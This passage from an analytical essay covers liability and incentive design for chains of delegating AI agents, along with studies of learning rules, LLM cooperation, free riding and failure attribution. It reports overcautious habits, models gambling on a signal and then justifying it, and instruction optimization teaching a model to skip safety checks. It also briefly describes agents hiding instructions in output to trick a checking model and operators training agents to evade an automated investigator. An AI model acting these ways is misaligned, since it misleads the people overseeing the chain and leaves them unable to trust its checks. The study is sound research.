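Both agents drift towards c and score 7 instead of 10. A smaller penalty therefore helps but doesn't always solve the problem, because the result depends on how much worse a mismatch is than the alternatives.

Longer chains make the problem worse because it is more likely that at least one agent is experimenting. While learning, an agent occasionally tries an action at random. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the chance that at least one of n agents is doing this as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the probability for each agent. If each agent experiments on a tenth of jobs, at least one is experimenting on 27% of jobs in a chain of three and 65% in a chain of ten, so a careful agent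 in the longer chain sees many failures it did not cause.

### Learning less from bad results

One remedy is to make agents learn more slowly from bad results than from good ones. An ordinary learner estimates each action's score, and after each attempt moves that estimate part of the way towards the score it got. In Matignon and colleagues' test, the estimate moved a tenth of the way. At that rate, if an agent estimated that choosing kilograms was worth 8 and then received −100, its estimate would fall by 10.8 to −2.8, and it would switch to calling a person.

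A hysteretic learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward a result that is better than expected, but only a hundredth of the way toward one that is worse. The same penalty lowers its estimate from 8 to 6.9, so it keeps trying kilograms. With a penalty of −100, hysteretic learners reached one of the best outcomes in 99.8% of trials. In the climbing game, which has one best outcome next to a heavy penalty, they succeeded in 99.5% of trials, compared with 12.1% for ordinary learners.

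Agents that completely ignored bad results did worse than ordinary learners in the penalty game, succeeding 50.6% of the time. They learn that kilograms and pounds can both score 10, but don't learn to avoid a mismatch. Each agent picks one of the two units, and about half the time they pick different ones.

Wei and Luke's lenient learner ignores most bad results at first and gradually starts to count them. Each action has a "temperature", T, that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent uses that action. When a result is worse than expected, the agent learns from it with probability:

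1 − e^(−1/(θT))

The setting θ controls how long the leniency lasts. If θ is 1, the agent learns from 2% of an action's bad results at the start, a third after using the action 600 times, and 95% after 1,000 uses.

Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game and ran it 10,000 times. These are the numbers of runs that ended with the best outcome:

| Game | Ordinary | Ignores all bad results | Hysteretic | Lenient |
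|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing game | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing game, some scores random | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,930 |
| Climbing game, all scores random | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 9,016 |

With tuning, even ordinary learners almost always solved the penalty game, so the climbing game is the better test. (Their method that ignores bad results also sticks with the first good action it finds, which prevents the mismatch between kilograms and pounds.)

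The last two rows are the most relevant to a delegation chain, where a job can fail even when every agent does its work properly. Hysteretic learners did badly when all the scores were random, because a lucky high score raised their estimates quickly and later low scores barely corrected them. Lenient learners did much better because they eventually gave bad results their full weight.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to a kind of training closer to how language models are trained. The method still makes actions more likely when they do better than average, but no longer makes them less likely when they do worse. It beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and a cooking game, and matched them on the other six.

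### When the harm is real

All of these methods work by ignoring some punishments. That is reasonable if a low score came from a partner that was still learning, but dangerous if it came from a real hazard, and the score alone doesn't show the agent which one caused it.

Suppose B's agent learns whether to take care in the freight chain while its partners are always careful. As before, care costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $90,000 failure from 6% to 1%. Each kind of learner would eventually settle on these estimates:

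| How B's agent learns | Estimated score without care | Estimated score with care | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −$5,400 | −$2,900 | Takes care |
| Hysteretic, a tenth of the weight on bad results | −$571 | −$2,091 | Skips care |
| Ignores all bad results | $0 | −$2,000 | Skips care |
| Lenient, after the lenience has worn off | −$5,400 | −$2,900 | Takes care |

The hysteretic agent underestimates the rare disasters that the penalty is supposed to prevent. To choose the careful option here, it would have to give bad results at least 43% as much weight as good ones. Wei and Luke's best setting for the climbing game gave bad results 0.1% as much weight.

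Zhao and colleagues' method would cause the same problem. If B's agent is currently careless on half of its jobs, its average score is −$4,150. A careless job that succeeds beats that average by $4,150, while a careful one beats it by only $2,150. If failures don't count, training reinforces carelessness almost twice as strongly as care.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats optimistic learning as a form of risk-seeking. In its test, two agents moved around a grid and lost 10 points at the best location if one of them strayed. Agents trained only to maximize their average score often settled for a worse but safer location, and optimism helped them reach the better one. Risk-seeking is useful when the worst result is a low score in a game, but few people would want it in an agent that handles dangerous goods.

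Lenient learning is safer because the leniency wears off, but only if the early failures happen in a simulator. An agent that took no care with 600 real shipments would cause about 36 failures and $3.2 million in losses, and it would ignore most of those failures.

Developers can often remove the cause of the over-caution instead. In the customs example, requiring everyone to use kilograms prevents the mismatch without weakening any penalty. A developer who controls the whole chain could also train each agent alongside partners that are already reliable, or replay each failed job to find out which agent caused the failure. When separate companies run the agents, a published standard is probably the easiest of these to arrange.

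### Language models that face a penalty

Language models may behave differently from these simple learners, because they have habits from earlier training and can be told about a penalty before it happens. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that a penalty made models less cautious in games where two players had to understand each other without having agreed on any signals. Players could play safe by revealing their information, but they incurred a penalty for doing so. To avoid the penalty, the models gambled on an arbitrary signal and then justified it as the only natural choice, though their partners often assumed a different one.

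This penalty was for taking the safe action, whereas the one in the customs game is for a mismatch. If a developer deducted points each time an agent called a person, the agents might start guessing the units instead.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a shared penalty for a bad outcome. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe could wipe out everything all six had left.

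If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of the catastrophe. Paying is therefore worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk from 10% to 100%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect against. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

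| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff across all risks (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Most of these models were too careful when the risk was low. A strong dislike of risk could explain why they paid when the risk was 10%, but not why they paid when it was zero. They paid at zero risk partly because the instructions didn't mention a goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's payment at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, though it still paid about 20 at 10% risk. With these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at 10% risk (7.7 units) than at 90%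 (20.1 units).

If agents in a delegation chain behaved like this, telling them about a larger shared penalty would hardly change how careful they were. But the right amount of care in a real chain is much less obvious than the fair share in the game.

The models did respond to their partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok, which contributed far more than their share. One unreliable partner could also make a group miss its target if the group left no margin for error. Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

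### Punishing individual agents

Other experiments let somebody punish individual players. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund, and one of them, the manager, could fine the others. Groups of Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and 100% with one. However, the agents in groups with a manager could also talk to each other, and in a separate test talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95%, so the fines may have added very little.

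Groups that mixed different models give a fairer comparison, because their agents could talk with or without a manager. When Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager, the share of cases with a contribution fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, but by only half a point in the group without it. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation in these tests, so the figures don't measure how much the agents gave.

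Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose in each round whether to join a group whose members could punish each other. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, free rode in 69% and 51% of their decisions, meaning they gave at most a quarter of their tokens. The four models without special training in reasoning never did. The rate for o3-mini ranged from 0% to 30% depending on how much reasoning it did, but didn't consistently rise or fall with more reasoning. These models are now very old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

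Punishment can also fall on the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that, in the experiment where punishment slightly lowered agents' contributions, agents that contributed more were punished more.

### Paying to check another agent's work

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested free riding in a setting closer to delegation. Each of two agents must choose from several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward for its own work. It can then post a warning.

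If both agents check and warn each other, each scores 0.65 minus the fee. If both do their own work instead, each scores 0.35, so the pair gains from checking when the fee is below 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked less as the fee rose.

Malenfant then fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's gain went to the agent that checked. Checking was worthwhile for that agent only if its share was larger than 0.35 plus the fee, so at a fee of 0.10 it needed more than 45%. Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. Skipping the check when the share is too small is the same free riding that made A, B and C careless when they split the $90,000.

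Some models often checked even when checking left them worse off. Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of these decisions and Opus in 46.3%. Both could identify which choice left them better off, and in some explanations they gave priority to the other agent's safety. But in the earlier test Fable checked only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, so a developer shouldn't rely on models to check against their own interest.

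Training on the team's result also taught one model to stop checking. Malenfant used a procedure that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise the average score. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the practice cases, the unsafe option always looked the most attractive, so the agents could avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer followed that pattern, and to zero when it always looked the least attractive. A simulated freight chain in which every error came from the same supplier could teach agents a similar shortcut.

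Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays each case with a different hidden hazard and rewards checks that change the outcome. Agents trained this way kept checking under all three patterns. Like the difference reward, this method needs a simulator that can repeat a case exactly.

None of these experiments used a delegation chain or measured whether a group penalty made agents refuse work or call a person too often. They can show whether models respond to the size of a shared loss, their own share of a benefit and the threat of a fine. But nearly all of them only described the penalty in the instructions, so they can't show whether training beside unreliable partners would make a language model overcautious.

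### Cautious agents and cautious operators

Operators can also do too little, but for a different reason. Under the full-harm rule, A, B and C turn down a useful freight job because each correctly expects to lose money on it. A refund changes that expectation, so they can accept the next job.

The agents in the customs game also start with a correct judgement, since calling a person is the best response when the penalty is large and the partner acts at random. But the habit can outlast those conditions. Once both agents always call a person, removing the penalty entirely doesn't change what they do, because an agent that tries kilograms by itself scores 0, while calling a person still scores 2.

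Both agents would have to switch at the same time, or a developer would have to retrain each of them with a partner that already uses kilograms. With such a partner, an agent scores 10 for using kilograms and 0 for calling a person, no matter how large the mismatch penalty is.

Language-model agents could show either kind of caution. To find out which, a developer could tell an agent that its new partner always uses kilograms and watch whether it still calls a person. An agent that was calling because it expected a mismatch should stop immediately. If it keeps calling, the habit probably comes from its training, and lowering the penalty is unlikely to fix it.

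## Can fault be traced along the chain, and what rules fit when it cannot?

A court that can tell which operator was careless has little need for a shared penalty, even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the court blames one operator after each failure of the freight chain and makes that operator pay the full $90,000. If the court blames the right operator with probability a, a lapse adds 0.05 × a × $90,000, or $4,500 × a, to the expected penalty of the operator that lapsed.

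A court that guessed among A, B and C would be right a third of the time, so a lapse would cost the operator an average of $1,500, the same as under equal shares. Care costs $2,000, so it is worthwhile only if the court is right more than 44% of the time. This assumes that an operator's own care doesn't change how often the court wrongly blames it for someone else's lapse. In a chain of ten, a guess would be right only 10% of the time, but the threshold would still be 44%.

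### How often investigators name the right agent

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems. A model must identify from each log the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts.

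Three experts wrote the answers. They spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Half an hour of an expert's time is a small expense in a dispute over $90,000, so the main obstacle to tracing fault by hand is the experts' uncertainty.

The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step at fault was right 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do much better. The table gives the best score in each column. Short logs average 9 steps and long ones 29.

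| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Three original methods with GPT-4o (2025) | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| Five commercial models (2026) | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

The 2026 percentages for long logs appear to come from only about 28 logs, so a few different answers would change them considerably. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, instead gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro hints from a small model trained to spot faulty agents and steps. With these hints, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 59% to 67% for agents and from 22% to 43% for steps.

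A court mainly needs to identify the agent at fault, because that agent's operator pays. Even the 2025 methods would pass the 44% threshold, but a court that was right 54% of the time would charge the wrong operator for nearly half of the failures. That accuracy may be enough to make operators careful, but few people would call the outcome fair.

Fault tracing also has to be accurate for each operator, not just on average. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of failed runs from *τ-bench*, a test for customer-service agents. A court that followed this rule in a delegation chain would give the earlier operators no reason to take care.

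High scores can also come from clues that have nothing to do with fault. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, avoids disputed answers by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. It has 12,326 such runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. Models trained on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after it. If courts or insurers relied on an automatic investigator like this, operators could learn which clues it used and train their agents not to leave them.

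Investigators may be more reliable across many failures than in any single one. In the long Who&When logs, which all came from one system, each of the three original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An insurer could use totals across many failures to set premiums even if a court couldn't rely on an investigator's finding in a single case.

### What a log leaves out

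Suppose a log shows that C's agent returned the wrong tariff code and that customs then held the shipment. Customs might have held it even with the right code, because A's agent had recorded the wrong weight. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log, and that an investigator has to return to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error and run the agent again.

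In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted 47 failed runs by a coding agent from many different steps, an average of 331 restarts per run, to see where the chance of success fell. They also asked four models to read the logs and name the first mistake.

The measured chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps the models named. Only 7 of the 188 answers picked the step where it fell most. Two of the models also reported mistakes in 8 out of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human software engineer raised only one such false alarm, but of the 10 steps tested from the engineer's answers, 5 showed no fall in the chance of success.

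The researchers often used only 16 restarts on each side of a step, so these measurements are noisy and could easily have missed a small fall. The runs also involved one agent, not a chain. Even so, a confident reading of a log is weak evidence of what caused a failure.

An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this in *ReplayRCA* by rerunning both the original action and the proposed correction, and counting only the difference in success rate. With one corrected action, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. They point out that a failure can sometimes be repaired at a step other than the one that caused it. B is therefore not responsible for C's mistake merely because B's agent might have been able to repair it.

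Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, although they controlled the agent and its tools. Replaying a real chain would be harder because A would need access to C's model, data and software. Restored copies can also mislead an investigator. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, copies made from the same saved state always agreed with each other but sometimes differed from the original run, because the saved state left out the program's position in a sequence of random numbers. They differed in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The final grade never changed, but an expert who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem.

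### An error is not always a lapse

Shen and colleagues also use the restarts to divide responsibility. Each step's share is the fall in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance at the start. Suppose a freight job starts with an 80% chance of success, which falls to 60% after C's work, 20% after B's and zero after A's. C's share is 20/80, or 25%, B's is 50% and A's is 25%. On a $90,000 loss, C would owe $22,500, B $45,000 and A $22,500.

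These shares measure where the job went wrong compared with how the agents usually perform, so they are a poor guide to carelessness. A careful operator can receive a large share if its agent makes a rare mistake, but an operator whose agent always gets a certain product wrong receives none, because the job had no chance of success even before that agent acted. Shen and colleagues exclude such tasks because the chance of success never falls. A court would probably consider a consistent mistake more blameworthy than a rare one, so it would have to compare each agent with the standard the law requires rather than with its own usual behaviour.

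### When several lapses are causes

Even a perfect replay may not identify one culprit. Suppose A, B and C all skip care and the job fails. An investigator corrects one lapse at a time to see what changes:

- If any one agent's check would have caught a wrong product description, correcting any of the three lapses prevents the failure. All three are causes, but the Who&When rule blames only the earliest.
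- If one unprotected agent is enough to let a thief in, correcting a single lapse changes nothing, so the investigator finds no cause at all.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such combinations with Shapley values, as some training methods do. In both examples, each operator would receive a third of the blame. Better tracing can therefore still result in a shared penalty, but the court would then have a reason for the shares.

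An agent may also fail because of the work it received. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Inherited problems accounted for 48% of the later failures. If C's work left B with little chance of success, the log would record the failure under B's agent.

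*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of tracking accountability in large groups of agents a "problem of many hands" and warns that central oversight may not be possible. Without that oversight, much of the evidence would have to come from the operators.

### Records, identities and signed reports

The most basic evidence is a record of each handoff, showing who asked for what, which agent did the work and what it returned. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes that nobody should be able to alter this record later, and that every agent should sign its messages with a cryptographic identity. A signature shows which identity sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true or that the company behind the identity can pay.

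B's signed reports would give A some information about C, which might include a quality score and the computing resources C used. A would still rely on B's judgement, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify how B does its checks. In early 2026 they noted that A2A had no standard place for a chain of signatures and let an agent mark a task as completed without further checks.

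How far A should trust B's signature depends on what B would lose if the report were wrong. Suppose C has been careless, and checking and correcting its work costs B $1,800. The check prevents a failure on 5% of jobs, so B will do it only if it would owe A more than $36,000 after such a failure (0.05 × $36,000 = $1,800). If their contract limits B's liability to $10,000, skipping the check costs B only $500 on average, so B does better by signing the report without checking.

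Records can also help agents catch errors before they cause harm. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models read the same false claim presented either as their own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or a memory file. They were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it seemed to come from somewhere else. Telling B's agent that a tariff code came from C's agent might therefore make it more likely to question the code.

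### Who gains from a false record?

Every operator may have a reason to mislead the others. C's agent could hide instructions in its output that trick the AI model that B uses to check the output. B could falsely claim to have checked C's work, then blame C after a failure. A could report a failure that never happened, to avoid paying B or to damage a competitor's reputation.

The more a penalty depends on records, the more reason operators have to falsify them. If the operator at fault pays everything, B can save $90,000 by making its own lapse look like C's. If all three pay equal shares, B owes $30,000 whoever lapsed, so it gains nothing by shifting the blame, though all three still gain by hiding the failure altogether. This advantage of equal shares partly offsets their weaker incentive for care.

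The best time to make a record is at the handoff, before anyone knows whether the job will fail. C could sign what it sent, B could sign what it received, and each could keep a copy, so that neither could change the record alone. They could still agree to deceive A, and would have a reason to if A or its insurer bore the loss.

A record of the handoff also doesn't show whether C tested its agent properly. To prove negligence, B would need evidence from inside C's company, and C has the most reason to withhold it. A court could presume carelessness if an operator failed to produce its records, much as the deposit scheme does.

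### Passing liability up the chain of contracts

Tomašev and colleagues would divide the problem into a series of two-party disputes. No operator can escape responsibility by blaming its subcontractor, so liability moves up the chain and each operator can then seek its money from the one below:

1. C completes its part of the job. B checks it and becomes answerable to A for it.
2. B adds its own work and sends the result to A with the signed reports. A checks it and becomes answerable to the user for the whole job.
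3. If the job fails, the user claims from A.
4. If the failure came from B or C, A claims from B under their contract. If it came from C, B then claims from C.

The user doesn't have to find C or explain what went wrong in the chain. A only has to show that the failure came from B's side of their handoff, and B can dispute the rest with C. If every claim succeeds, each operator pays for its own lapses and A bears the 1% risk that remains when everyone is careful.

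The incentive weakens further down the chain if some of the claims fail. C pays only if A wins against B and B then wins against C. Suppose each claim against an operator whose side caused the failure has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and that nobody wins a claim against a careful operator. This is how much a lapse adds to the expected bill of the operator that lapsed, with a fourth operator, D, working for C:

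| Chance that each claim succeeds | Lapse by A | Lapse by B | Lapse by C | Lapse by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 70% | $4,500 | $3,150 | $2,205 | $1,544 |
| 60% | $4,500 | $2,700 | $1,620 | $972 |

Taking care costs $2,000, so D skips it at 70%, and both C and D skip it at 60%. A and B lose whatever money they fail to recover, so they have a reason to inspect the work below them.

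The scheme also protects only people who have a contract with someone in the chain. A user can claim from A, but a stranger whose personal data leaks, or a buyer who dealt only with the user, would still have to rely on tort law or a statute.

### Testing a firebreak at A

In a long chain, the user can't be expected to audit every subcontractor, and one lost claim can leave the loss with the wrong company. A liability firebreak avoids this by making one agent either answer for everything downstream or ask the human. Tomašev and colleagues compare the first option to insuring the user and call the liability "non-transitive". I take this to mean the agent can't pass the cost on to its subcontractors.

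Suppose the user is the seller of the goods and owes its buyer $90,000 if the shipment fails. If A accepts the firebreak, it must cover that loss whichever operator lapsed. Any lapse adds $4,500 to A's expected costs, so A has a reason to take care itself and to pay up to $4,500 to prevent a lapse by B or C. It also can't wait for another operator to do the checking, because nobody else has money at stake.

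The outcome then depends on A's assets and its influence over the others. The costs below include $2,000 for each operator whose care A pays for.

| A's position | Who takes care | Chance of failure | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $90,000 and secure care from B and C | A, B and C | 1% | $6,900 |
| Can pay $90,000 and secure care from B only | A and B | 6% | $9,400 |
| Can pay $90,000 but has no influence over B or C | A | 11% | $11,900 |
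| Has only $30,000 | Nobody | 16% | $4,800 |

If the job brings in $7,500, an operator with enough money should accept it only if the operator can make both B and C careful. Otherwise, the operator should stop and ask the human. This is sensible because the job does more harm than good when B or C is careless.

The last row shows the judgment-proof problem again. An operator with $30,000 will accept the job and take no care, so a firebreak has to come with a deposit or insurance large enough to cover the harm.

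Stopping to ask the human can also fail. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. If A's agent asks, "May I use C?", the user probably knows less about C than A does. A useful request would have to state the risk, the possible loss and the name of whoever will pay.

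Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AP2, a payment protocol, could help build firebreaks. It uses signed "mandates" that authorise an agent to spend up to a set amount. This limits how much money an agent can waste, but not the other harm it can do. For example, an agent with a $500 budget can still send a $90,000 shipment to the wrong place.

A second firebreak at B might help if A has no influence over C. B would promise to cover any failure that came from its own work or C's, and A would cover the user. An investigator would then only need to find out which side of the handoff between A and B caused the failure. B is also better placed than A to make C careful, because B chose C and has a contract with it.

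### What each rule needs to know

The rules differ in how much somebody has to find out after a failure:

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict joint liability with contribution | The loss and who was in the chain | A lapse adds only $1,500 to an operator's bill if all three can pay |
| Marginal-harm rule | Who lapsed, and how likely failure was without each lapse | It needs good records, and may charge nobody when several lapses were each enough |
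| One liable party named by law | The loss and who had the named role | That party may lack money or influence over the others |
| Liability passed up by contract | Which side of each handoff the failure came from | Failed claims weaken the incentive further down the chain |
| Firebreak at A | The loss and A's acceptance of liability | A must be able to pay and to make B and C careful |

The marginal-harm rule needs the most information, but it still works if the court makes small errors. Suppose only B lapsed, and the court overestimates the 1% risk that would have remained had B taken care. The court then charges B too little, but B still has an incentive to take care as long as the court's estimate is below about 3.8%.

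A law that names one liable party affects incentives much as a firebreak does, except that the party doesn't choose job by job whether to accept liability. The law could make the operator that dealt with the user liable to everyone the chain harms, including strangers. Nobody would then need to trace the failure before the victim was compensated. Gabison and Xian object that nobody would improve the subagents under such a rule. They are right if the liable operator can't influence its subcontractors. But if it can demand evidence of care and refuse to hire subcontractors that don't provide it, they will have to improve to get work.

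Joint liability is the better fallback when nobody can predict which operator will have money, because the victim can claim compensation from any of them. If A can't influence B or C, and nobody can tell who was careless, the full-harm rule is the only one discussed so far that gives all three enough reason to take care. It needs a refund to avoid discouraging useful jobs.

The law could also combine these rules by making A pay the victim in full, then letting A recover from B or C if it can prove which of them lapsed. While C is careless, evidence that lets A recover the loss is worth up to $4,500 per job to A, so A has a strong reason to require signed records at every handoff. Careful subcontractors could use these records to defend themselves, and A could treat a refusal to sign as a warning.
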